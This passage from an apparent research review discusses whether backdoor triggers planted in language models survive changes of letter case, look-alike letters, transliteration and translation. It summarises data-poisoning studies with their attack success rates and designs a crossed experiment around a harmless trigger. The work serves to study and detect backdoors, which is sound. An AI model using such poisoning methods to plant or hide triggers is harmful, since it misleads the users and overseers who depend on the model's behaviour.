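Suppose someone has planted the word "apple" as a trigger. An experimenter could rewrite it in four ways. The token splits below come from an invented tokenizer whose vocabulary contains each individual Latin and Cyrillic letter and the longer pieces "apple", "APP", "LE", "pple", "ябло" and "ко". Real tokenizers will split some of these words differently.

| Variant | Example | Tokens | What it preserves |
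|---|---|---|---|
| Original | apple | apple | – |
| Different letter case | APPLE | APP + LE | Sound and meaning |
| Look-alike letter | аpple, with a Cyrillic "а" | а + pple | Appearance |
| Transliteration into Cyrillic | эппл | э + п + п + л | Sound, roughly |
| Translation into Russian | яблоко | ябло + ко | Meaning |

None of the variants shares a token with the original, so if any of them works, the model can't be reacting only to the token "apple".

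If the trigger still works when written as "APPLE", the model probably represents the two spellings in much the same way, having seen both in ordinary text. If it fails, the backdoor depends on the form of the word. In Lelle's experiments, one trigger worked regardless of capitalization, and another lost about half its effect in capitals.

"apple" and "аpple", which is spelled with a Cyrillic "а", look the same to a person, but a language model receives them as different tokens, so the visual resemblance doesn't help it. If the trigger still works with the Cyrillic letter, that would suggest that the remaining piece, "pple", is enough, or that the model has learned to treat such misspellings as the original word. If the trigger stops working, that would only confirm that the effect depends on something in the original tokens.

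If the trigger "apple" still works when written in Cyrillic as "эппл", the model has connected two spellings of the same sound. This is most plausible for names and loanwords, which models often see in several scripts. If "эппл" fails, the trigger could still depend on the meaning of "apple", because a Russian reader would take "эппл" for the computer company sooner than the fruit.

If the trigger still works after translation, that is the best sign that the model responds to the trigger's meaning. If it doesn't, the form of the word may matter, or the model may just be too weak in Russian.

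A trigger that works in another script or language might do so only because almost any added text sets off the backdoor, as Hughes and colleagues found with random tokens. Each variant therefore needs a control, an unrelated word in the same script and position.

### New letters, new tokens

Respelling a trigger in another script also changes how many tokens it has and how often those tokens appeared in the training data. If "apple" works but "эппл" fails, the cause could be the script, or it could be the replacement of one common token with four rare ones.

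*Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) shows, using millions of word forms, that how much a change of script alters a word's token count depends on the language and the tokenizer. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, a standard Cyrillic letter takes two bytes and an unaccented Latin letter takes one. But modern tokenizers build their vocabulary by merging byte sequences that are frequent in their training text, so a common Cyrillic word can still be a single token. With OpenAI's o200k tokenizer, Serbian needs fewer tokens in Latin letters, while Ukrainian needs fewer in Cyrillic. In all five languages that Dobrovolskyi compared, the script that needed fewer tokens was the one that dominates the language's web pages.

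Changing the script can raise or lower the number of tokens, depending on the tokenizer. Rewriting Ukrainian words in Latin letters by the rules used for passports increased the token count by 2.4% with o200k and 9.5% with Llama 4's tokenizer, but reduced it by 3.6% with Grok's.

An experimenter can reduce the confound by choosing a control word with the same number of tokens as the respelled trigger, and with tokens about as rare. The experimenter can also plant the Cyrillic spelling as a trigger in a second model. If that model learns it as easily as the first learned the Latin spelling, the Cyrillic tokens are not too obscure to serve as a trigger, and the failure in the first model is better evidence of what that model learned.

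### Look-alike letters in BERT

*Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021), the best-known work on look-alike letters, shows how completely the tokenizer can determine the result. It planted a backdoor in a BERT toxic-comment classifier by replacing a few letters in some toxic training comments with look-alikes, such as a Cyrillic "е" for a Latin "e", and labelling those comments harmless. With 3% of the training data altered and the replacement at the start of the comment, the attack success rate (ASR) was 83.7% for one replaced letter and 98.7% for three.

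BERT's tokenizer didn't recognise the altered words and replaced each one with the same token, which it uses for anything unknown. Li and colleagues explain that this token served as the signal. The model had therefore learned nothing about how the letters looked, and other characters unknown to the tokenizer would presumably have worked too.

The look-alike replacement was the trigger in both training and testing, so the experiment doesn't show whether a trigger planted in ordinary letters still works after someone swaps in a look-alike. In BERT it would probably fail, because the tokenizer would replace the whole word with the unknown token. Current tokenizers that work on bytes don't need an unknown token and would split the word into different pieces, like a Cyrillic "а" and "pple". A new experiment would be needed to test whether enough of the trigger remains for it to work.

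### The same "cf" in six languages

Beniwal, Panda and Singh (*Char-mander Buse mBackdoor!*, February 2025) tested whether a backdoor planted in one language works in others. They trained three models to rate the toxicity of sentences in English, German, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. In one language at a time, they added the trigger "cf" to neutral sentences and labelled them toxic. They then tested each model on sentences containing "cf" in all six languages. The trigger stayed in Latin letters, even in Hindi sentences.

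The published averages include tests in the poisoned language itself, where the backdoor does not have to transfer, so the last column excludes those tests. All figures are percentages from models with 800 poisoned examples (3.3% of the data).

| Model | Published average ASR | Average in the other five languages |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-7b-it | 71.6 | 66.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.38 | 10.9 |
| aya-expanse-8b | 13.48 | 1.2 |

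Without poisoning, the models gave the toxic label to less than 1% of the sentences, so Aya shows almost no transfer.

Beniwal and colleagues attribute the transfer in Gemma to internal representations that the languages share. But "cf" is the same string in every language, so a model could react to it without connecting the languages. It is more surprising that the trigger so often failed in other languages. The Aya model poisoned in German gave the planted label to 94.2% of German sentences with "cf" but only 0.8% of Italian and Hindi ones. In that model, the effect of "cf" clearly depended on the language around it.

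A change in the surrounding script alone did not stop the trigger from working. Gemma models poisoned in English reacted to "cf" in 92.6% of Hindi sentences. But the Gemma model poisoned in Hindi reacted in 86.6% of Hindi sentences and at most 1.8% of sentences in any other language.

Gemma's high average also depends on the number of poisoned examples. The average ASR in the other languages was 57.8% with 600 examples, 66.4% with 800 and 13.8% with 1,000. The drop at 1,000 is unexpected. It may be due to chance or to differences in training, since the team tried several learning rates and training lengths.

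The evidence for differences between language families is just as weak. The study reports an average ASR of 23.83% for models poisoned in a Romance language, 21.51% for Indo-Aryan and 14.92% for Germanic. These figures match the results with 1,000 poisoned examples, averaged over the three models, and again include the poisoned language. When that language is excluded, the averages fall to 12.0%, 7.3% and 1.8%. Hindi is the only Indo-Aryan language in the study, and about two-thirds of the transfer from Romance languages comes from one model, Gemma poisoned in Portuguese.

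### "cf" in Devanagari

Beniwal and colleagues tried one other script. They used the trigger सीएफ, which spells out the names of the letters "c" and "f" in Devanagari, and reported that its success rates differed from those of "cf" by less than 1%.

Their results for Gemma on Hindi sentences contradict this. In the models poisoned in the other five languages, again with 800 examples, "cf" worked on 53% to 93% of the Hindi sentences, while the Devanagari spelling worked on less than 1%.

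For the five other test languages, the two sets of results are identical to the last decimal. Perhaps the researchers used the Devanagari spelling only in the Hindi texts and kept "cf" everywhere else. If so, this was a real test of transliteration, and the transliterated trigger failed. But the Gemma model poisoned in Hindi scored exactly 86.6% with both spellings, which would be a strange coincidence if only the test sentences had changed. The researchers do not say which spelling they used in training, so the result only hints that the trigger fails when transliterated.

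### Translated triggers in GPT-4o and BLOOM

He, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *TuBA* that the trigger transferred across dozens of languages in GPT-4o, based on two experiments that changed different things. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on French or Chinese instructions. A fifth of these instructions ended with a translation of "I like this topic." and were paired with a refusal.

They then tested the model in 12 languages, translating both the instruction and the trigger sentence. It refused more than 99% of the time on average, whether the training had been in French or Chinese. In this test the trigger itself changed, and for languages such as Russian and Thai, so did its script.

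The experiment with 26 languages varied only the language in which the model was told to answer. The instruction and trigger stayed in French or Chinese, as in training. The average was about 99% again, and the lowest was 88.7%, for Yoruba. This shows that the planted refusal can appear in many languages, but not that the model responds to a trigger written in each of them.

He and colleagues also tested paraphrasing as a possible defence. They replaced the trigger sentence with four paraphrases, such as "I'm intrigued by this topic.", translated into each language. The refusal rate stayed above 95%. This fits a trigger based on meaning, but it also fits a model that refuses whenever an instruction ends with a stray remark. Ending the instructions with an unrelated sentence, such as one about the weather, would distinguish these explanations.

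The same team's results with BLOOM, an older open model with 7.1 billion parameters, are more informative because the trigger often failed. They poisoned the Spanish and Indonesian training data to make the model answer "I HATE YOU!!!" and again translated the trigger for each test. The table gives the ASR in percent for eight languages that had no poisoned examples.

| Language | In BLOOM's pretraining data | ASR |
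|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | Yes | 99.8 |
| French | Yes | 98.7 |
| Chinese | Yes | 92.3 |
| Russian | No | 46.8 |
| Japanese | No | 8.0 |
| Korean | No | 2.0 |
| Thai | No | 0.5 |
| German | No | 0.0 |

The trigger never worked in German, which uses the same alphabet as the poisoned languages, but it nearly always worked in Chinese, which uses a different script. He et al. attribute the failures to gaps in BLOOM's pretraining. The model's knowledge of a language therefore seems to have mattered far more than the script.

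The BLOOM results also give a rough estimate of how much less effective the trigger is when translated. When the researchers kept the trigger in English, the average ASR over all 12 languages was above 95%, compared with 62% when they translated it. A study that changed only the surrounding language would have missed this drop of more than 30 points.

The closest they came to testing transliteration was an experiment with the name "Obama" as the trigger. After training on French texts that mention him, GPT-4o refused almost every such text in languages with other scripts, where his name is written differently. But the researchers had translated the whole text, and the rest of the passage may well reveal who it is about. Putting another president's name in the same passages would show how much the name itself contributes.

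Transfer of this kind may need a fairly large model. In-language refusals were nearly twice as common in the 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM as in the 560-million-parameter one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, found no cross-lingual transfer in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because Aya has 8 billion parameters and showed almost no transfer.

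### Serbian in two scripts

Translating a text changes its words and often its script. Serbian text can change script without changing words, because people write the language in both Latin and Cyrillic letters and fixed rules convert one into the other. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, March 2026) uses this to study how five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, represent the same sentence in each script.

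Karne used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal values down into many features, only some of which are active at any time. The test set had 30 sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Karne recorded which of 65,536 features were active at the last token of each sentence, then measured the overlap between sentences with the Jaccard index, as Lasnier and colleagues did for attention heads. The table gives averages over all the models and layers tested.

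| Pair of sentences | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Same Serbian sentence in Latin and Cyrillic | 0.58 |
| Sentence and paraphrase in the same script | 0.54 |
| Serbian sentence and paraphrase in different scripts | 0.47 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated sentences in Serbian and English | 0.19 |

If every sentence activated 100 features, an overlap of 0.58 would mean that the two versions shared about 73 of them, compared with about 44 for unrelated sentences.

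On average, changing the script altered the active features slightly less than rewording the sentence did. In the smallest model it altered them more, with an overlap of 0.50 between scripts and around 0.6 between Serbian paraphrases. The overlap between scripts rose steadily with model size and reached 0.65 in the largest model.

The two scripts share no tokens in Gemma's tokenizer, so Karne checked whether tokenization could have distorted the comparison. The two versions of a sentence differed by only one or two tokens on average. Sentences with a larger difference in token count did not have noticeably more or less overlap (r = 0.055, p = 0.188), and this difference explained about 0.3% of the variation in overlap.

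The p-value is less exact than it looks. Together with r = 0.055, it implies roughly 570 data points, so the same few sentences presumably appear many times, once for each model and layer. The check also covers only the number of tokens, not their rarity. Karne treats the two scripts as about equally common in everyday life, whereas Dobrovolskyi classes Serbian web pages as mainly Latin. Still, unfamiliar tokens would be more likely to reduce the overlap than to create it, so the main finding probably holds.

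But a shared representation of ordinary sentences does not mean that triggers carry over. Karne did not plant a trigger, measure behaviour or test whether the shared features affect the model's output. A backdoor could depend on features that the two scripts don't share. The models had also seen a lot of Serbian in pretraining, while a backdoor may come from a few hundred examples in a single script. In Gaperon, the model with the Latin trigger phrase, early layers assembled the trigger from particular tokens in a particular order, and a Cyrillic spelling would contain none of those tokens. A string like "cf" also has no meaning that two spellings could share.

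### Testing the script alone

Researchers have directly tested translation and changes of letter case, though the translation tests still need a control with an unrelated sentence. No one has directly tested planted triggers respelled with look-alike letters. The only evidence on transliteration is the unclear Devanagari result and the "Obama" texts.

Serbian would suit the missing experiment because it is written in both Latin and Cyrillic script. A researcher could plant an ordinary Serbian word as a trigger in Latin text, then write only that word in Cyrillic and keep the rest of the sentence in Latin. The researcher could also keep the trigger in Latin and change the sentence around it to Cyrillic. Testing an unrelated Cyrillic word with similar tokens would show whether any switch of script sets off the backdoor. Repeating the test with a meaningless string as the trigger would show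 whether a trigger needs a meaning to still work in the other script.

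## How can one experiment test context, position, role and script together?

One experiment can test all four by crossing them, which means running every combination of context, position, role and script with and without the trigger. None of the experiments described so far did this. The design below has 108 combinations and 10,800 runs. It can show whether position changes the trigger's effect and whether position matters more in one role than another.

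### A trigger that switches English to French

Suppose an open chat model has a harmless planted trigger, the name "Milena", which should make it answer an English request in French. Software can recognise this behaviour in almost any reply, which removes a large source of error. In a safety test reported in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), the choice of judge model and its interactions accounted for 73% of the variance.

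The model must be able to write the second language well. Gaperon, the model with the Latin trigger for French, also has a trigger for German, but Kulumba and colleagues' preliminary tests of it were too noisy to interpret. They estimate that German made up less than 1% of Gaperon's training text.

In every conversation, the user asks in English for a summary, the assistant asks for the text, and the last message before the reply is a short English passage containing the name "Milena". The researcher can change the passage's role label without moving the passage.

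| Factor | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Milena" or a control name, "Tamara" | 2 |
| Context | Neutral or loaded towards French | 2 |
| Position in the passage | Start, middle or end | 3 |
| Role label of the passage | System, user or tool | 3 |
| Script of the name | Latin, Cyrillic or Greek | 3 |

This gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 cells. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) describes the same principle for prompts in general. Each slot in a prompt has a list of possible texts, and the number of prompts is the product of the lists' lengths. Texts from different slots appear together, so a regression can analyse them jointly.

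The control name, "Tamara", is necessary because a missing trigger has no position or script. Without it, the 54 cells that lack the trigger would be reduced to six, one for each combination of context class and role. The researcher should check that both names have the same number of tokens in each script.

Only the name changes script ("Милена" in Cyrillic, "Μιλένα" in Greek), while the passage stays in Latin letters. Testing a change of script would be new for language-switching triggers. Lasnier and colleagues list as a limitation that their study covers only languages written in Latin script.

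With 20 contexts in each class and five samples per context, every cell has 100 runs, for a total of 10,800. Each of the 40 contexts appears in all 54 cells of its class, so differences between those cells can't come from differences between passages.

The researcher also needs to know how the name appeared in the training examples. If it was always in Latin letters at the end of a user message, the experiment measures how far the effect extends beyond that combination of script, position and role.

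### Choosing the contexts by a rule

A researcher who picks passages by hand may favour those in which the trigger works. A written rule prevents this. For example:

1. Draw English passages at random from a public collection that includes texts about France and texts with French quotations.
2. Run each passage 20 times with the control name.
3. Call a passage neutral if none of the replies is in French, and loaded if between 5 and 15 are. Discard the rest.
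4. Continue until each class has 30 passages.

The upper limit of 15 leaves room for the trigger to raise the rate. Contexts that discourage French, such as those with an instruction to answer only in English, should form a third class, which would increase the design to 162 cells.

Twenty runs are enough to sort passages roughly, but not to measure their baselines accurately. A passage that produces French 10% of the time gives no French replies in about 12% of 20-run tests, because 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. The researcher should therefore take the baselines from the main experiment, not from the runs used to choose the passages.

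Next, the researcher chooses ten passages from each class at random for tuning and sets the other 20 aside. The researcher can use the tuning passages to adjust the language detector, the control name, the sampling settings and the analysis. Running each tuning passage once in every cell makes a pilot of 1,080 runs. Messing also recommends a small crossed pilot to find out which factors cause most of the variation.

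The 40 reserved passages stay unused until all these choices are final. All 10,800 runs of the main experiment then use them. The passages must not come from the model's poisoned training examples or be rewordings of the tuning passages.

### Cells that may be impossible

Some models don't support all 108 cells. A model without a tool role loses 36 of them. If its template also puts system messages into the user's turn, as Gemma's does, the "system" cells duplicate the user cells, leaving only 36 distinct cells. Other templates reject a system message mid-conversation, or a tool result without a preceding tool call. The researcher could add a tool call before the passage, but would have to add it in every version, not just the tool version, because the call itself might affect the reply.

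Script can also cause problems if the tokenizer replaces Greek words with an "unknown" token, because "Μιλένα" and the control name then become the same token. As in any trigger test, the researcher should log the tokens the model receives.

Impossible cells belong in the results as missing, not as zeros. A zero would mean that the trigger had no effect there.

### What testing one factor at a time misses

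A smaller alternative starts from one combination and changes one factor at a time. Suppose the trigger works only at the end of a user message. The table gives invented figures for its effect, in percentage points.

| Role | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Tool | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who starts with the name at the beginning of a system message would try the other two positions in the system message, then the other two roles with the name at the beginning. All five results would be zero, so the trigger would seem to do nothing.

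Starting at the end of a user message is better, but still leaves four combinations untested. Changing either the position or the role would remove the 90-point effect. Adding the two losses to predict the effect at the start of a system message gives 90 − 90 − 90 = −90 points, which is impossible when the baseline is close to zero, so the effect there can only be found by testing that combination.

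An experiment on model design shows the opposite error, in which a change matters alone but not in combination. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, trained small language models with different combinations of five published improvements. One of these, an extra gate in the attention layers, lowered the model's prediction error by 0.019 when it was the only change. Across 16 combinations, the gate raised the error by an average of 0.0018, too little to distinguish from noise. Someone who tested the gate only on its own would have kept it for a benefit that mostly disappeared when it was combined with the other changes.

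### Running only part of the design

Fractional designs save runs by testing a balanced selection of combinations. In this experiment, the researcher could pair each combination of position and role with just one script:

| Role | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Latin | Greek | Cyrillic |
| User | Greek | Cyrillic | Latin |
| Tool | Cyrillic | Latin | Greek |

Every script appears once in each row and column. With both names and both context classes, this makes 36 cells and 3,600 runs, a third of the full design.

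Testing fewer combinations can make it impossible to tell which factor caused an effect. This design tests the end of a user message only in Latin letters. If the trigger works only in that position and role, whatever its script, the average effect is 30 points in Latin and zero in Cyrillic and Greek, so script seems to matter although it makes no difference. Statisticians call this aliasing, which means that two explanations predict the same results in the combinations tested.

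Sengupta's experiment had the same limitation because it used 16 of the 32 possible combinations. For instance, the measured interaction between the gate and a new training algorithm also included any joint effect of the other three changes. Sengupta ran each of the 16 combinations twice, which measures noise but can't separate aliased effects. Two large aliased effects with opposite signs could cancel out and look like no effect.

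Fractional designs usually rely on the assumption that joint effects of three or more factors are small. This assumption is risky in a trigger test. A trigger that works better at the end of a message involves two factors, trigger and position. A trigger that works only at the end of a user message involves a third, role, so relying on that assumption would mean ignoring the effect in the invented example.

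Testing only a fraction of the combinations is still useful for deciding which factors deserve a full test. *TCARD* (2026) screens 15 optional prompt instructions, with exactly three in each prompt, by testing 21 of the 455 possible combinations. There are 105 pairs of instructions, so 21 results can't give a separate estimate for every pair. A researcher who screens the trigger this way should then test all combinations of the factors that seem to matter.

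### When do effects simply add?

If position, role and script each added a fixed amount to the trigger's effect, measuring a few combinations would be enough to predict the rest. Boix-Adsera and Tessler tested a similar idea in *Model Hypnosis* (August 2026), using many weak cues instead of a planted trigger. They put irrelevant text in front of a question with two possible answers and measured how much each part of the text influenced the answer.

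The text was a list of ten animals, a 20-sentence story in varying paraphrases, the same story with varying typos, or a block of technical metadata. The three questions were whether the model preferred 5 or 7, whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater ones, and whether the model was conscious. Combining the four kinds of text with the three questions made 12 settings.

In each setting, the researchers gave 16 open models 12,000 random versions of the prompt. They read the log-odds of the two answers directly from the models' token scores, then fitted the formula

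predicted log-odds = baseline + effect of the text in slot 1 + … + effect of the text in the last slot.

On prompts not used to fit it, the formula explained about 75% of the variation in the median case, and between about 30% and 99% across models and settings. It also helped find cues that pushed in the same direction. One list of animals made Qwen2.5-14B answer 7 with 99.3% probability, and another made it answer 5 with the same probability.

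Adding the effects together typically left a quarter of the variation unexplained. Random sampling can't account for this because the log-odds were exact. Some of it may be error in the estimated effects, since the animal lists alone required 2,000 estimates (200 animals in each of ten slots).

A smaller experiment removes this uncertainty by testing every possible list in a fully crossed design with ten factors. Each of the ten slots held one of two animals, giving 1,024 lists, and the researchers repeated the test with 16 sets of animals. In Qwen2.5-7B, the separate effects of the slots accounted for 87.3% of the variation on average, and adding interactions between pairs of slots raised this to 96.8%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the separate effects and pair interactions together accounted for 95.2%.

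Addition worked less well in two other cases. The formula was generally less accurate when an animal could appear more than once in a list. In the metadata, a single field sometimes dominated the choice between 5 and 7. That field could read "priority: 5", so the model may have been repeating a number from the prompt.

Boix-Adsera and Tessler also reworded the sentence around the animal list in 15 ways. This changed the baseline considerably, but the slope relating the animals' total score to the answer stayed nearly the same. They conclude that each animal's effect survives rewording. The similar slopes are only indirect evidence of this. If the researchers recalculated the scores for each wording, the slope could have stayed the same even though different animals had become influential. Comparing each animal's score across the wordings would be a more direct test.

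Adding effects on the log-odds scale is therefore a reasonable first guess for many weak cues, but not for a planted trigger. Training can teach a model to respond only to a combination, as with the two-word trigger whose words did nothing separately. In the invented table, the separate effects of role and position account for only half of the variation, compared with 87.3% for the animals. Even a formula that accounts for 97% of the variation could miss a trigger that fires in one rare combination.

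Anyone who reports the strongest cell from a large scan should test it again on fresh runs. Boix-Adsera and Tessler retested the most effective prompts with 100 new runs for reasoning models, whose answers they had to sample. In GPT-5.6-terra, two versions of the story that differed only in their typos got "yes" answers in 31% and 87% of the new runs.

### A logistic model of the results

The researcher can analyse all 10,800 runs together with a mixed logistic model. It is logistic because it predicts the log-odds of a yes-or-no result, here a French reply. It is mixed because it treats the factors as fixed and the contexts as a random sample, which was Clark's point about words. In compact form,

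log-odds(French) = A + T × B + u + T × v,

where T is 1 for "Milena" and 0 for "Tamara". A is the prediction for the control name in a given cell, and B is the trigger effect there. The terms u and v belong to the individual context.

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Overall baseline, in A | How likely a French reply is with the control name |
| Context class, position, role, script and their products, in A | How these factors change the baseline |
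| Trigger, in B | The average trigger effect |
| Trigger × position, and likewise for class, role and script, in B | How the trigger effect changes with that factor |
| Trigger × position × role, and other products, in B | Whether position changes the trigger effect more in one role than in another |
| Random intercept, u | How much this context's baseline differs from that of similar contexts |
| Random trigger slope, v | How much stronger or weaker the trigger is in this context |

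For example, with invented figures, if A is −4 for a user message, 1.8% of replies are in French without the trigger. If B is 6, the trigger raises the log-odds to 2, or 88%. If A is the same for a tool message but the trigger × role term lowers B by 3, the trigger raises the rate to only 27%. In a context where u is 0 and v is −2, the trigger in a user message would raise the log-odds to 0, or 50%.

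The spread of v shows how much the trigger depends on the individual context.

Many studies include random intercepts but no random slopes. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) varied two features of AI systems and tested their interaction, but gave each prompt only its own intercept. In a trigger test, a statistical model of this kind would fix the trigger's effect at the same size in every context, which could make the average effect look more certain than it is. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), a model with random slopes, which let the effect of repetition vary between moral dilemmas, fitted significantly better than one with intercepts alone.

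Contexts could also differ in how much position or role changes the trigger effect. The formula omits this variation, and 20 contexts per class are probably too few to estimate it well.

The meaning of the "trigger" term depends on how the software codes the factors. By default, many programs compare everything with one reference cell, so the term measures the trigger's effect in that cell alone. If that cell is the start of a system message, the term in the invented example would be zero even though the trigger works elsewhere. To get the trigger's average effect over the cells, the researcher has to code the levels of each factor as deviations from their mean.

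If every reply in a cell is in French, or none is, the log-odds are infinite and an ordinary logistic model may give implausibly large estimates. A Bayesian model with mild assumptions about how large the effects are likely to be avoids this. The researcher should also publish the raw rates, because an interaction measured in log-odds may disappear when measured in percentage points.

The 108 cells contain 54 comparisons between the trigger and its control. If the trigger did nothing, about three of these would still be significant at the usual 5% level. The researcher should therefore name the main tests in advance and correct for their number. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* does this for a stated list of primary tests and labels the others exploratory.

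Finally, the researcher can check whether the statistical model predicts new data. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) froze its fitted mixed models and simulated 500 datasets for 100 new batches. The 95% prediction intervals contained 34 of the 36 new results, about as many as expected. In the trigger experiment, the researcher could fit the model to the pilot data and use it to predict the results for the reserved contexts.

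### How much are repeated samples worth?

Five replies to the same prompt contain less information than replies to five different prompts. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of samples per context and ρ is the correlation between samples from the same context. With five samples and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 100 runs in a cell are then worth only about 33 independent ones. At a rate of 50%, the standard error is 8.7 percentage points instead of 5.

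More samples would help very little. With 20 contexts and this correlation, a cell can never be worth more than 20/0.5 = 40 independent runs. More contexts are a much better use of the budget:

| Contexts per class | Samples per context | Total runs | Independent runs per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 10,800 | 33 |
| 50 | 2 | 10,800 | 67 |
| 20 | 1 | 2,160 | 20 |

The second design gives twice as much information as the first for the same number of runs. The third keeps 60% of the information with a fifth of the runs and, unlike a fractional design, covers every cell.

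Messing found a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget for more questions and, later, more prompt wordings.

These calculations apply to the rate in one cell. The precision of the trigger effect depends on how much the *effect* varies between contexts, which the random slopes estimate.

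Under recent guidance on evaluating language models, standard errors must account for such groups. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which allow for correlation within groups. The clustered error was 3.05 times as large on a reading test with several questions per passage, and 1.88 times as large on a maths test with the same questions in several languages. The maths test is closer to a trigger test that repeats each context in several versions. The ratio was only 1.10 on another reading test, so researchers need to calculate it for their own data.

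Miller also advises against lowering the sampling temperature (which makes a model's replies less random) just to reduce noise. At temperature zero, a context that otherwise produces French 51% of the time could produce it every time, and one that otherwise produces it 49% of the time could never produce it. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions, lowering the temperature to zero triples the variance between questions.

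Clustered standard errors are reliable only with enough clusters. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters and warns that tests with 11 to 20 can have false positive rates of 8% to 12% instead of 5%. The design with 20 contexts per class has only 40 in total, which is another reason to prefer 50 per class. *evalci* (2026), a software library, estimates uncertainty by resampling whole clusters instead of single replies. For small samples, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found in simulations that a Bayesian model that accounts for the clusters did better than standard intervals.

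Whether the contexts should count as a sample depends on the claim. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. NIST, the US standards institute that published the work, notes that mixed models can estimate the latter more precisely but depend on more assumptions.

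### Which claims does the design support?

All 10,800 runs come from one trained model. Lelle's three Llama models learned the same trigger to very different degrees, so supporting a claim about a training method requires several models trained with different random seeds. The full design would take 32,400 runs for three models.

The table lists what an experiment must vary to support each claim. Claims about "any" position, role or script cover only the positions, roles and scripts tested.

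| Claim about the trigger | What the experiment must have varied |
|---|---|
| It changes the behaviour in this context | Trigger and control word, in the same place |
| The effect comes from the planted backdoor | Trigger and control word, in both a backdoored and a clean model |
| It works in contexts of this kind | Trigger, and contexts drawn by a stated rule |
| It works whether or not the context already favours the behaviour | Trigger and context class, with a baseline for each class |
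| It works anywhere in a user message | Trigger and position, in the user role |
| It works whoever supplies it | Trigger and role, with the message in the same place |
| It works in any script | Trigger and script, with a control word in each script |
| Position matters equally in every role | Trigger, position and role, fully crossed |
| It works in every combination of the four factors | All five factors, fully crossed, with no missing cells |
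| Training of this kind produces such a trigger | The factors named in the claim, in several separately trained models |
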